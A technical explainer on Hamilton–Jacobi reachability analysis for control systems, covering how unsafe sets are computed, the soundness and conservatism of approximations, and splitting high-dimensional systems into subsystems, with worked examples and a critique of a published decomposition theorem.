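# Splitting High-Dimensional Safety Analysis into Smaller Problems Without Losing Its Guarantees

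## What a safety analysis computes and why its cost grows exponentially

Reachability analysis is a family of mathematical methods that use a model of a moving system to work out which starting conditions can end in failure. One version is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the equation it solves. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and planning routes for many vehicles at once. The method covers every behaviour the model allows, including the worst, and produces a set of safe states and a control rule that keeps the system within that set. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Researchers have found many ways to reduce it, but most put the safety guarantee at some risk.

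### States, inputs and two kinds of backward set

The state x is a list of n numbers that describes the system at one moment, and n is called the dimension. For a car, the state might include position, heading and speed. The state changes at a rate dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where the control u is the input that someone chooses to keep the system safe, and the disturbance d is anything that may work against it, such as wind, another vehicle or an uncertain parameter. Both u and d stay within known bounds. The analyst also fixes a target set, which here contains the failure states unless stated otherwise, and a horizon, the length of time over which failure matters.

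The backward reachable set contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system to be in the target at a given later time, whatever the control does. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the target at some time within the horizon, again whatever the control does. An example adapted from Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* shows the difference. A point moves right at speed 1, and its control changes its height at any rate between −1 and 1. The target is a failure box that spans 5 to 7 horizontally and −2 to 2 vertically. If the point starts at position 4 and height 0, it reaches position 5 after one time unit and can have climbed or sunk by at most 1, so it must hit the box. After four time units it is at position 8, past the box. The starting state is therefore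 in the tube for a horizon of 4 but not in the backward reachable set for time 4.

A crash counts whenever it happens, so a safety analysis needs the tube. Collecting the backward reachable sets for all end times is no general substitute: Mitchell shows that their union can be smaller than the tube, because each set lets the controller pick its input with the end time already in hand. (Usage varies, and several older papers write "reachable set" for the tube.)

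Forward reachability starts from a set of initial states and computes every state the system can reach. If the system has to be safe under every possible input, the forward and backward computations give the same verdict. The verdicts can differ once a controller chooses the input. One could then compute a forward tube, the set of states that some trajectory from the initial set reaches whatever the controller does, and check whether it contains a failure state. Suppose the moving point starts somewhere in a box from 0 to 2 horizontally and −4 to 4 vertically. The forward tube tapers to a tip at position 6, inside the failure box, although every start is safe because the point has at least three time units to clear a height of 2. If the heights are swapped, so that the starting box spans −2 to 2 vertically and the failure box spans −4 to 4, the forward tube stops at position 4, short of the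 failure box, although a point that starts at position 2 and height 0 cannot avoid the box. The forward tube can therefore flag a safe set of starting states as unsafe and miss an unsafe one. Both errors arise because it allows a different starting state for each input, whereas the safety question fixes the starting state before the controller chooses the input.

Running many simulations does not prove that a system is safe, because each run follows only one trajectory, from one state, under one control history and one disturbance history. Simulation is the usual way to disprove safety, as Mitchell notes, while a proof has to account for infinitely many trajectories. Even if the disturbance takes one of only two extreme values in each twentieth of the horizon, testing a single starting state under a single control requires 2^20 runs, about a million. A simulated crash also doesn't prove that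 the starting state is unsafe, since a different control might have avoided it.

### The value function and its equation

To make the question computable, the analyst picks a function l(x) that is zero or negative on the failure states and positive elsewhere, most often the signed distance to failure. Its value is the margin at one moment. A trajectory's score is its smallest margin over time, so a score of zero or less means the trajectory touched failure at some point, even if it left again. Scoring only the final moment would produce the backward reachable set instead. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate basic tasks.

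The value function V(x, t) is the worst margin along the trajectory that starts from state x at time t, under the best control and the worst disturbance. It is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set, the tube of the failure states.

Who moves first matters in such a game. The usual convention lets the disturbance respond to the current control but not to future control. Wind does not react to a pilot, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and the convention covers that one.

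Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give the equation for V in its now common form, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x) at the final time T,

where H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The Hamiltonian, H, is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The minimum of two numbers is zero when at least one is zero and neither is negative, so one of two statements holds at every state and time.

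If l(x) − V = 0, the trajectory's margin from failure will never be smaller than it is now.

The branch ∂V/∂t + H = 0 applies when the worst moment lies ahead. V then stays constant along the optimal motion, because getting nearer to that moment does not change how bad it will be.

Without the l(x) − V branch, the equation would describe a game scored only at the final time, and a controller could do well by passing through the failure set and leaving before the end. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) prevents this by letting the disturbance slow or stop the motion. If a trajectory enters the failure set, the disturbance can freeze it there until time runs out, so the final-time game still yields the tube. This change replaces H with min{0, H} in the equation and makes the second branch unnecessary.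 The unsafe set can therefore only grow as the horizon lengthens.

V often has kinks where its gradient does not exist, and there it satisfies the equation in a generalised sense, called a viscosity solution. Elsewhere, the gradient indicates the locally best evasive direction. While the state is outside the unsafe set, the controller can apply any control for the moment, but on the set's boundary it must apply the u that attains the maximum in H.

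### Two accounts and one transfer

The following two-account example is small enough to solve by hand. Two balances, x1 and x2, each fall at rate 1. A manager can move money from the second account to the first at a rate u between −1 and 1, a negative rate meaning a transfer the other way:

dx1/dt = u − 1, dx2/dt = −u − 1.

The horizon is 1, there is no disturbance, and failure means that either balance is at or below zero at any time.

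Adding the two equations removes u, so the sum of the balances falls at rate 2 whatever the manager does. After one time unit the sum is x1 + x2 − 2, which must be positive if both balances are positive. A state is therefore safe only if x1 + x2 > 2 and both balances are positive at the start.

These conditions are also enough. Under a constant rate u the final balances are x1 + u − 1 and x2 − u − 1, and both are positive if u lies strictly between 1 − x1 and x2 − 1. That interval is not empty, because the sum exceeds 2. It overlaps the permitted range from −1 to 1, because x1 > 0 puts its lower end below 1 and x2 > 0 puts its upper end above −1. Neither balance can ever rise, so balances that are positive at the end were positive throughout. (For the same reason the backward reachable set and tube coincide here.) The true safe set is therefore

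x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 2.

From (1.5, 0.7), for instance, a steady u = −0.4 leaves 0.1 in each account. From (0.9, 0.9) nothing works.

With l(x) = min{x1, x2}, the same reasoning gives the whole value function:

V(x, t) = min{ x1, x2, (x1 + x2)/2 − (1 − t) }.

Both branches of the equation appear in this formula for V. Where the third term is the smallest, ∂V/∂t = 1 and H = ½(u − 1) + ½(−u − 1) = −1, which sum to zero. The danger there comes later, as the total shrinks. Where x1 is the smallest term, V equals l, because the manager can hold that account level by sending it everything, so the margin will never be worse than it is now.

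### Solving on a grid

Few systems can be solved by hand. The standard numerical method stores a value of V at every point of a grid over the state space. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes how its software library does this. The solver starts from l(x) at the final time and works backward. At each grid point it estimates the gradient of V from neighbouring points, finds the control that maximises the rate of change and computes H. It adds a little artificial smoothing for numerical stability, then updates V by H times a small time step. For a tube, the solver also keeps the smaller of the old and new values at each point. The time step must be short enough that the fastest motion in the model crosses at most about one grid cell, so a finer grid needs more steps as well as more points. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the work by 2^(n+1), or sixteen in three dimensions.

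Researchers check such solvers on a pursuit game between two aircraft, often under the name Air3D. Each aircraft has two position coordinates and a heading, six numbers in all. But a collision depends only on where one aircraft is relative to the other, and three numbers suffice for that. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, fix the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis, and write the pursuer's relative position (x1, x2) and relative heading x3 as

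dx1/dt = −v + v cos x3 + a·x2

dx2/dt = v sin x3 − a·x1

dx3/dt = b − a.

Here a is the evader's turn rate (the control) and b is the pursuer's (the disturbance), both between −1 and 1. The speed v is 5, and a collision means a distance of 5 or less, so the failure set is a cylinder around the heading axis. The tube stops growing after about 2.6 time units. It is widest for aircraft flying in opposite directions. For aircraft on the same heading, it is no larger than the collision disc, since identical aircraft flying in parallel do not get closer to each other.

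The game is a standard test case because it has an exact solution when the aircraft are identical. Mitchell and colleagues compared their grid result with about 240,000 exact boundary points and found an average error below 3% of a grid cell and a maximum error of about one cell. They also tested precomputed tubes on about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The numerical error can have either sign, though, so this accuracy does not by itself make a grid solution sound, which would require that it never classify an unsafe state as safe.

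### The curse of dimensionality

A grid with 100 points along each of n dimensions has 100^n points. At 8 bytes per point, one copy of V takes 8 megabytes in three dimensions, 8 terabytes in six and 800 exabytes in ten. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

Better software and hardware have raised the limit only slightly. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. Bui and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. At six dimensions, that memory can hold a single array of 8-byte values only if the grid has fewer than 40 points per axis.

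The cost of the fastest recent solver also grows exponentially with dimension. As Weekly and Bayen (2026) write in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, "We only move the constants". Their solver computes the two-aircraft tube in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, with 51 points per axis, which is fast enough to repeat the analysis while a robot is moving. A four-dimensional pursuit game at the same resolution takes 222 milliseconds, 25 times as long. A six-dimensional problem would need about 70 gigabytes for one array, even at 4 bytes per value, and the card has 20.

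For a closely related class of problems, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general, whether or not it uses a grid. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989, in a result that *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (2017) cites, that the work needed to solve smooth decision problems with continuous states to within an error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2n+m), where n and m are the dimensions of the state and the action. With six state variables and one action variable, halving the error multiplies this lower bound by 2^13, or 8,192. Their theorem covers decisions with random outcomes rather than games against a disturbance, and it bounds the work for the hardest problems in a broad class. A particular system may be much easier, for example because some of its variables never influence the others.

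## Deciding which errors a guarantee can tolerate

Most ways of reducing this computation return a set that differs somewhat from the true unsafe set. If the computed set is too large, the controller avoids some states that are harmless. If it is too small, the controller may let the system enter a state from which no input can prevent failure.

An analysis is sound if it never classifies an unsafe state as safe. A sound analysis is conservative if it classifies some safe states as unsafe, and exact if it classifies every state correctly. Research on neural networks often also uses the term "complete". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines a computed set of network outputs as sound if it contains every output the network can produce, and as complete if it contains no others, so an exact set is both sound and complete.

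### The safe direction for each set

Soundness requires some sets to err on the large side and others on the small side.

| Set | Effect of including too much | Effect of including too little | Approximation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set | False alarm | Unsafe state called safe | Over-approximation |
| Safe operating region | Unsafe state called safe | Lost room to operate | Under-approximation |
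| States from which the controller can surely reach a goal | Promise that may fail | Missed opportunity | Under-approximation |
| Forward tube under every possible input | False alarm | Missed path to failure | Over-approximation |

The unsafe set and the goal set come from almost the same computation. Bansal and colleagues explain that, to compute the goal set, the analyst swaps the maximum and the minimum in the Hamiltonian, because the control tries to reach the target and the disturbance tries to prevent it. But a numerical error that slightly enlarges both sets is harmless for the unsafe set and dangerous for the goal set.

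Since V ≤ 0 marks the unsafe states, any function that lies at or below the true V everywhere gives a sound answer. In a simple case, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) replaces two disc-shaped obstacles with one large disc that covers both. The margin shrinks or stays the same at every state, so V cannot rise. Mitchell and colleagues apply the same principle to the rules of the game by favouring the disturbance whenever a choice has to favour one player.

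### Combining approximations

Unions and intersections preserve the direction of containment. If A′ contains A and B′ contains B, then A′ ∪ B′ contains A ∪ B, and A′ ∩ B′ contains A ∩ B. Complements reverse it, because everything outside A′ is also outside A. An over-approximation of the unsafe set therefore yields an under-approximation of the safe set. To over-approximate "A but not B", an analyst needs an over-approximation of A and an under-approximation of B.

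If several sets over-approximate the same set, their intersection does too, and it is at least as tight as any of them. Mitchell and Tomlin use this to combine low-dimensional computations. Similarly, the union of several under-approximations is itself an under-approximation, at least as tight as any of them.

Projection drops some state variables from a set, and back-projection lifts the result to the full space by allowing every value of the dropped variables. The lifted set is a prism that contains the original and extends without limit in the dropped directions, so it can never fit inside a bounded set. Mitchell and Tomlin point out that this is a problem for a flight envelope, the region of states within which an aircraft can keep flying safely. An over-approximated envelope would wrongly include states from which the aircraft cannot keep flying safely.

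The two-account example has the same problem. Its safe set projects onto the two axes as x1 > 0 and x2 > 0. The intersection of the two prisms loses the condition x1 + x2 > 2, so it contains every pair of positive balances, including the doomed state (0.9, 0.9). Projecting the unsafe set instead, following the complement rule, gives a sound but useless answer. For any value of x1 there is an unsafe state with x2 ≤ 0, so the projection covers the whole x1 axis and its prism covers the whole plane, which means every state is treated as unsafe.

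Mitchell and Tomlin were investigating a change of coordinates as a possible solution. Dividing each coordinate of x by the squared length of x maps the region outside a bounded envelope to a bounded region. The analyst can enclose that region in a box and map everything outside the box back to the original coordinates. For a circular envelope, the result is a cloverleaf of four overlapping discs that lies inside the envelope and covers about 82% of it.

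### Testing a split with "there is" and "for every"

Intersections and unions preserve containment only for sets that are already approximations of the right kind. When an analyst computes a set for each part of a system separately, a short logical test shows whether the combined set errs in the right direction. Let P and Q be statements about two parts of the system, where each statement depends on the control u. The symbol ∃u means "there is a control u for which", and ∀u means "for every control u".

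- ∃u (P or Q) is equivalent to (∃u P) or (∃u Q).
- ∀u (P and Q) is equivalent to (∀u P) and (∀u Q).
- ∃u (P and Q) implies (∃u P) and (∃u Q), but the reverse can fail.
- (∀u P) or (∀u Q) implies ∀u (P or Q), but the reverse can fail.

The quantifier "there is a control" distributes over "or" but not over "and", while "for every control" distributes over "and" but not over "or". When the quantifier distributes, solving the parts separately gives the same result as solving them together. Otherwise, only one direction of the equivalence is guaranteed.

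In the two-account example, a state is safe if a single transfer rate keeps both balances positive. From (0.9, 0.9), u = 1 protects the first account and u = −1 protects the second, but no single rate protects both. Every state that is safe for the whole system is also safe for each account separately, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the set rebuilt from the parts contains the true safe set and can also include unsafe states like this one. The split is therefore unsound, because a computed safe set may leave out safe states but must not include unsafe ones.

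Some failures require both parts to fail at once. For example, two vehicles collide only if they overlap in both horizontal coordinates. A state leads to a collision at a given time if, for every control, both overlaps occur at that time. "For every" distributes over "and", so the split is exact. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, base their proofs on this kind of step and classify each combination of target and shared inputs as exact, conservative or not recoverable.

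Parts that assume incompatible values of a shared control can make the answer unsound, but incompatible disturbances only make it more conservative. Suppose again that failure requires both parts to fail. If one disturbance can make both fail together, then some disturbance can make each fail separately. The converse may be false because the two parts may need incompatible disturbances, in which case the rebuilt unsafe set is too large but still sound. For goals, too, incompatible disturbances make the answer more conservative but not unsound.

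The phrase "at some time" is also a "there is" statement. Intersecting two separately computed tubes of failure states may therefore produce false alarms, which are states from which the vehicles overlap in one coordinate now and in the other later. The order of "there is" and "every" also matters. If there is a time at which every control fails, then every control fails at some time, but the reverse doesn't follow because different controls can fail at different times. The tube can therefore contain states that are not in the union of backward reachable sets.

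### Where errors enter

Errors can come from the model, the numerical solver, the decomposition or the final check. A proof that covers only some of these sources does not guarantee safety against errors from the others.

Every result is about the mathematical model, as Mitchell notes, and applies to the machine only as far as the model describes it accurately. One remedy is to treat an uncertain parameter as a disturbance. This can be too pessimistic because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, it lets a constant parameter change from moment to moment.

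Numerical solvers add their own error. The answer from a standard grid solver approaches the true one as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, but on any actual grid the error can have either sign. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, instead compute lower and upper bounds on the true answer. They divide the state space into cells and use known limits on how fast the functions can vary to bound the failure margin throughout each cell. For each control, they find every cell that the system might enter at the next step. Assuming the worst of these cells gives a lower bound on V, and assuming the best gives an upper bound. The whole cell is safe if the lower bound is positive and unsafe if the upper bound is zero or negative. The algorithm splits the remaining cells and repeats the calculation.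 Counting any cells still unclassified at the end as unsafe keeps the result sound.

This guarantee applies to a model that moves in discrete time steps, so it does not rule out a failure between steps. In the experiments, the upper bound also relies on a finite list of allowed controls.

Sources differ on whether an older family of grid methods, based on viability theory, guarantees the direction of its errors. Mitchell and colleagues say it includes schemes that guarantee an over- or under-approximation. Tabbara and colleagues cite a theorem under which the set computed for a discrete-time system can err in either direction and may label unsafe states as safe. An analyst therefore has to check the theorem for the particular scheme.

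Decomposition error does not shrink as the grid gets finer. Even exact solutions for the two separate accounts would mark (0.9, 0.9) as safe.

The final check can also fail if it tests an approximation at sampled points and misses a bad region between them. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for a neural network that approximates V. It uses a logic solver to search for any state and time at which the network violates its equation by more than a fixed tolerance. If the solver proves that none exists, the tolerance holds throughout the region under study.

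A proved bound on the error in V can repair the direction of an approximation. If a computed function W differs from V by at most ε at every state, then

{W ≤ −ε} ⊆ {V ≤ 0} ⊆ {W ≤ ε}.

The set on the right is a sound over-approximation of the unsafe set, and the set on the left is an under-approximation. The repair requires an error bound that holds everywhere, and measuring errors at selected points, as in the two-aircraft game, does not provide one.

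### Grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee covers every state in the region, under stated assumptions about the model. Tabbara et al. and Solanki et al. both aim for this guarantee.

A weaker guarantee holds only with some probability, and its meaning depends on what is random. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) estimates V from N random samples instead of storing it on a grid. Its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and it separately bounds the errors from smoothing and simplifying the equation. It adds the bounds and shifts the threshold by the total, as in the formula above. This guarantee can fail if the algorithm draws unlucky samples. Other methods bound, with a stated confidence, the share of states that violate a condition, so even a successful run may misclassify some states.

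Such a share can understate the danger. Small errors in V change whether a state is classified as safe only near the boundary of the unsafe set, and a controller that intervenes only at the boundary lets the system reach those states. Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as the number of pieces grows. If each of ten pieces has a guarantee that holds with probability 99%, the probability that all ten hold may be as low as 90%.

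Test results are the weakest grade. Mitchell and colleagues found no missed conflicts in about 1,600 cases from the Oakland air traffic data. If those cases were independent random draws, they would support a miss rate below about 0.2% at 95% confidence, but only for similar traffic. Tests are still useful alongside a proof because they can expose faulty software. Tabbara and colleagues simulated one random start from each of 973,616 cells that their method had certified as safe for a simple car model. Every run kept at least the guaranteed margin for 1,000 steps.

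### Measuring conservatism

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analysis that labels every state unsafe is always sound. A useful report therefore gives both the share of unsafe states labeled safe, which must be zero, and the share of safe states labeled unsafe, which are false alarms.

If each of the two accounts has a balance between 0 and 2, the possible states form a square, half of which is safe. A manager who never makes a transfer can certify the states where both balances exceed 1, a quarter of the square. This rule catches every unsafe state but raises false alarms on half the safe ones. Checking each account separately, with full use of the transfers, raises no false alarms but misses every unsafe state where both balances are positive.

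A volume ratio is the size of the computed set divided by that of the true set. In this square, the no-transfer rule marks an unsafe area 1.5 times the true one. If the balances range up to 4 instead, the ratio rises to 3.5, although the share of safe states with false alarms falls from 50% to 36%. The ratio therefore means little unless the analyst also states the region. It also depends on the dimension. A box that is 10% too wide along every axis has 1.21 times the true volume in two dimensions and about 2.6 times in ten.

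The true set is usually unknown in the problems that most need approximation. Inner and outer bounds still limit how conservative the result can be, because only the states between them remain unclassified. In problems that combined a goal with a failure set, Tabbara and colleagues classified between 88.0% and 97.7% of the volume for systems of two to four dimensions. For a five-dimensional vehicle model, they classified only 11.5% before the computer ran out of memory.

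Volume also gives equal weight to states the system visits often and states it hardly ever visits. For an air traffic controller, the three false alarms in the Oakland data are a more useful measure because they reflect actual traffic.

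## Splitting a system into self-contained subsystems

A car's east-west and north-south motions both depend on its heading, but its position in one direction doesn't affect its speed in the other. Chen and colleagues use this kind of independence to replace one large reachability problem with several smaller ones. For some targets, the recombined answer is exact apart from the numerical error in the smaller solutions.

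### The procedure

The method starts by sorting the state variables into three groups: z1 for the first part, z2 for the second, and zc for the variables common to both. Their rates of change must have the form

dz1/dt = f1(z1, zc, u)

dz2/dt = f2(z2, zc, u)

dzc/dt = fc(zc, u).

A solver can then compute the motion of (z1, zc) without knowing z2, and the motion of (z2, zc) without knowing z1. Each pair is a self-contained subsystem. The subsystems may share the control as well as zc, and zc may be empty. The same scheme works for more than two subsystems.

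The standard example is a car that drives at a constant speed v and steers through its turn rate ω:

dpx/dt = v cos θ, dpy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω.

Here z1 is the position px, z2 is the position py, and the heading θ is the common variable. The three-dimensional car splits into two two-dimensional subsystems, (px, θ) and (py, θ). If the speed also varies, it is a common variable too, and the four-dimensional car splits into two three-dimensional subsystems.

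To find the groups in a larger model, the analyst can start with one variable, list every variable in its rate of change, then do the same for each listed variable until no new ones appear. The starting variable and the listed variables form the smallest self-contained subsystem that contains the starting variable. The two-aircraft game cannot be split this way because each relative position coordinate appears in the other's rate of change, and any group that contains either coordinate must contain all three of the game's variables.

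The target must also split between the subsystems. In an intersection target, a state counts as a failure only if its first part is in a set T1 and its second part is in a set T2. In a union target, either is enough. A square obstacle, |px| ≤ 0.5 and |py| ≤ 0.5, is an intersection target. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) point out in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* that such a target has to be rectangular only in the variables that the subsystems do not share. If a failure set does not split, the analyst can project it onto each subsystem. This enlarges the set, so the analysis remains sound. For example, a round obstacle is replaced by the square around it, which has 27% more area.

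The analyst then solves each subsystem on its own grid, back-projects the results to the full space, and takes their intersection if the target is an intersection or their union if it is a union. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, expresses this with value functions, taking the larger of the two subsystem values for an intersection and the smaller for a union.

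### The car by hand

Suppose the car has speed 1, can turn at any rate between −1 and 1, and currently faces along the px axis. From which positions will it be inside the square obstacle after 0.5 time units, however it turns?

In the first subsystem, driving straight moves the car forward by 0.5, and turning as hard as possible reduces this to sin 0.5, about 0.479. Every control therefore leaves px between −0.5 and 0.5 only if px starts between −0.979 and 0. In the second subsystem, the hardest turn moves the car sideways by 1 − cos 0.5, about 0.122, so every control leaves py between −0.5 and 0.5 if |py| starts at or below 0.378. The intersection of these two sets of starting positions is a rectangle, which is the exact answer for this heading.

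For example, if the car starts at px = −0.9 and py = 0.45, no steering keeps it out of the obstacle's px range. But a hard left turn takes py to 0.572, past the obstacle's edge, and the car avoids a collision as long as it stays outside the obstacle's range in one coordinate.

### Why the recombined set is exact

Let A(s) be the backward reachable set of the failure states for a time s ahead, and let A1(s) and A2(s) be the corresponding sets of the subsystems. For an intersection target, Chen and colleagues prove that A(s) is exactly the intersection of the back-projections of A1(s) and A2(s). The proof is a chain of equivalent statements about a starting state z:

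1. z is in A(s).
2. For every control, the trajectory from z is in the failure set at time s.
3. For every control, part 1 is in T1 and part 2 is in T2 at time s.
4. For every control, part 1 is in T1 at time s; and for every control, part 2 is in T2 at time s.
5. The projections of z are in A1(s) and A2(s).

The step from 2 to 3 uses the shape of the target. It also uses self-containment, because each part of the full trajectory has to be the trajectory that its subsystem would follow alone. The step from 3 to 4 distributes "for every" over "and", which is valid even though the subsystems share the control.

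The matching theorem for goals applies to union targets, where reaching either subsystem's goal is enough. The set of states from which the controller can reach the target is then exactly the union of the back-projected subsystem sets, because "there is a control" distributes over "or".

The theorem for failures also yields a controller. A state outside the unsafe set is safe in at least one subsystem, so the controller can follow that subsystem's evasive control and ignore the other. *What is Reachability Decomposition?* illustrates this with a car approaching a box. One subsystem's solution is to turn left and the other's is to turn right, and either turn avoids the box. If the failure set is the cross formed by the two strips, escaping from one strip can leave the car in the other.

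In the two-account example, the accounts have no common variables and share only the transfer rate. Let failure now mean that both balances are at or below zero at time 1. The manager can hold the first account level with u = 1, so A1 is x1 ≤ 0. The manager can hold the second account level with u = −1, so A2 is x2 ≤ 0. The rebuilt set is x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0.

Solving both accounts together gives the same set. If the manager transfers a total of U, the final balances are x1 + U − 1 and x2 − U − 1. For both to be at or below zero for every U between −1 and 1, we need x1 ≤ 0 (from U = 1) and x2 ≤ 0 (from U = −1). The state (0.9, 0.9) is outside this set because the manager can save one of the accounts. It is unsafe only under the original definition, which counted the loss of either account as a failure and so makes the target a union.

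### Shared and separate inputs

If each subsystem has its own control and no control affects the common variables, all four combinations of target become exact, since each subsystem can choose its best input without constraining the other. The limits on the inputs must also be separate, because controls under a joint limit count as shared. He and colleagues use the example of a point that chooses its two velocity components under one limit on its total speed. With a limit of 1, each subsystem can assume a velocity of 1, but having both velocities at once would require a total speed of 1.41.

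Chen and colleagues classify the backward reachable sets as follows.

| Target | Shared control, no shared disturbance | Shared control and disturbance | Separate controls, no shared disturbance | Separate controls, shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure if both parts fail | Exact | Conservative | Exact | Conservative |
| Failure if either part fails | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Exact | Conservative |
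| Goal if both parts succeed | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Exact | Conservative |
| Goal if either part succeeds | Exact | Conservative | Exact | Conservative |

In the cases marked "not recoverable", the rebuilt set wrongly treats some unsafe states as safe. These states are known as leaking corners and need a separate repair.

A shared disturbance can add only a little conservatism. Chen and colleagues added disturbances of up to 1 to each of the car's velocity components and up to 5 to its turn rate. The turn-rate disturbance affects both subsystems, and the rebuilt unsafe set was slightly too large. When they removed that disturbance, the rebuilt set matched the directly computed one.

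### What the split saves

Chen and colleagues also solved the full three-dimensional problem for the car and the square obstacle, without disturbances, and the result was indistinguishable from the decomposed one. With 251 grid points per dimension, the direct solution took about 80 minutes on a desktop computer and the decomposition took about 30 seconds. The full grid has 15.8 million points, while each of the two smaller grids has 63,001. The decomposed result is also slightly more accurate, because grid solvers add less artificial smoothing in fewer dimensions.

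The six-dimensional example is a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. Its state consists of horizontal position and velocity, vertical position and velocity, tilt, and tilt rate. Two thrusts control it, and both affect every part of the motion. The two subsystems share tilt and tilt rate, so each has four dimensions. With 50 points per axis, a full grid would have 15.6 billion points, while the two smaller grids have 12.5 million in total. Earlier researchers had broken the same quadrotor's backflip into a series of simpler models because the full model was too large.

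A ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover splits further, into subsystems of four, four and two dimensions, one for each axis of motion. Each has its own control and wind disturbance. The target is a goal that requires all three positions to be within range at once, and the theorems cover this case only because the controls are separate. Solving this model takes about as much computation as solving the six-dimensional one. No direct solution exists to compare with either quadrotor result, so confidence in them depends on the proofs and the accuracy of the four-dimensional solutions.

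The dimension of the largest subsystem determines how much computation and memory the analysis needs. For fully decoupled systems, which share neither variables nor inputs, Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, describe a drop from k^n to k^m, where k is the number of grid points per axis, n is the dimension of the full system, and m is the dimension of the largest subsystem. When subsystems share variables, each one must include them, so splitting saves little in a model with many shared variables. Storing the rebuilt value function on a full grid would bring the memory requirement back to k^n. Chen and Tomlin recommend rebuilding it only near the current state, which takes a few lookups in the subsystems' smaller tables.

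Some models can be split into subsystems after a change of coordinates. Kaynama and Oishi (2009), in *Schur-Based Decomposition for Reachability Analysis of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, transform linear models into decoupled or weakly coupled subsystems, then back-project and intersect the subsystem sets to over-approximate the true set. They tested this on systems with three, four and eight dimensions. The analyst still has to express or enclose the target in the new coordinates.

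### Rebuilding a tube

These theorems concern the state at one given time, but a safety analysis needs the tube. For an intersection target, the intersection of the back-projected subsystem tubes always contains the true tube. This holds because if every control has some time at which both parts fail, then every control has some time at which part 1 fails and some time at which part 2 fails. The argument also holds with shared controls and disturbances. The result is sound but need not be exact, which is why Chen and colleagues mark this case as not recoverable.

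The drawback is false alarms. For example, the car at px = −0.9 and py = 0.45 is in both subsystem tubes because it is within the obstacle's py range now and will enter its px range later. However, a hard left turn still takes it past the obstacle.

For these targets, Chen and colleagues instead rebuild the backward reachable set for each time within the horizon and take the union. This union can be smaller than the tube. According to the preprint's Theorem 3, the two are equal whenever every one of these sets is non-empty, but a one-dimensional example contradicts this.

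Up to position 5, a point moves right at a speed that the controller can vary between 1 and 2. Beyond 5 it gradually slows, and it stops at 10. The failure states are the positions from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. A point that starts between 10 and 11 stays there, so the backward reachable set contains that interval at every time, and the theorem's condition holds.

Suppose the point starts at −2 and the horizon is 2. At the lowest speed it reaches 0 at time 2, and at any higher speed it arrives sooner, so every trajectory enters the failure set. At time s, the possible positions fill the interval from −2 + s to −2 + 2s. For all of them to lie between 0 and 1, s would have to be at least 2 and at most 1.5, which is impossible. The starting state is therefore in the tube but in none of the sets. The same is true of every starting state from −2 up to but not including −1. Around the first interval,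 the tube runs from −2 to 1, while the union of the sets runs only from −1 to 1.

Chen and colleagues make an error when they link a single trajectory to a backward reachable set. They take a state outside all the sets and a control that avoids failure at the end of the horizon. They argue that this control must avoid failure throughout, because if the trajectory were in the failure set at an earlier time s, its starting state would be in A(s). But a state belongs to A(s) only if every control leads to failure at time s, and they consider only one control. In the example, a point that starts at −2 and moves at speed 2 is at 0 after one time unit, inside the failure set. At speed 1 it would be at −1, outside the failure set, so −2 is not in A(1). The non-emptiness condition doesn't help, because it requires only that each set contain some state, not this particular one.

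This check covers the theorem as stated in the preprint. Chen and colleagues published the journal version in November 2018, and anyone relying on the theorem should compare the wording there and look for a correction.

The algorithm of Chen and Tomlin, which computes a tube by keeping the smallest rebuilt value over time, also fails on this example. Suppose the moving point has a second coordinate that stays at 0, and failure means that the first coordinate is between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 1. From a first coordinate of −1.5, with a horizon of 2, the algorithm returns a margin of +1/6, which marks the state as safe. The state is unsafe, with a true margin of −1/2, because every trajectory passes through the middle of the failure interval. Chen and Tomlin's own test, a four-dimensional collision game between two quadrotors, did not reveal this error, since their result agreed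 with about 24 million exact boundary points to within one grid cell.

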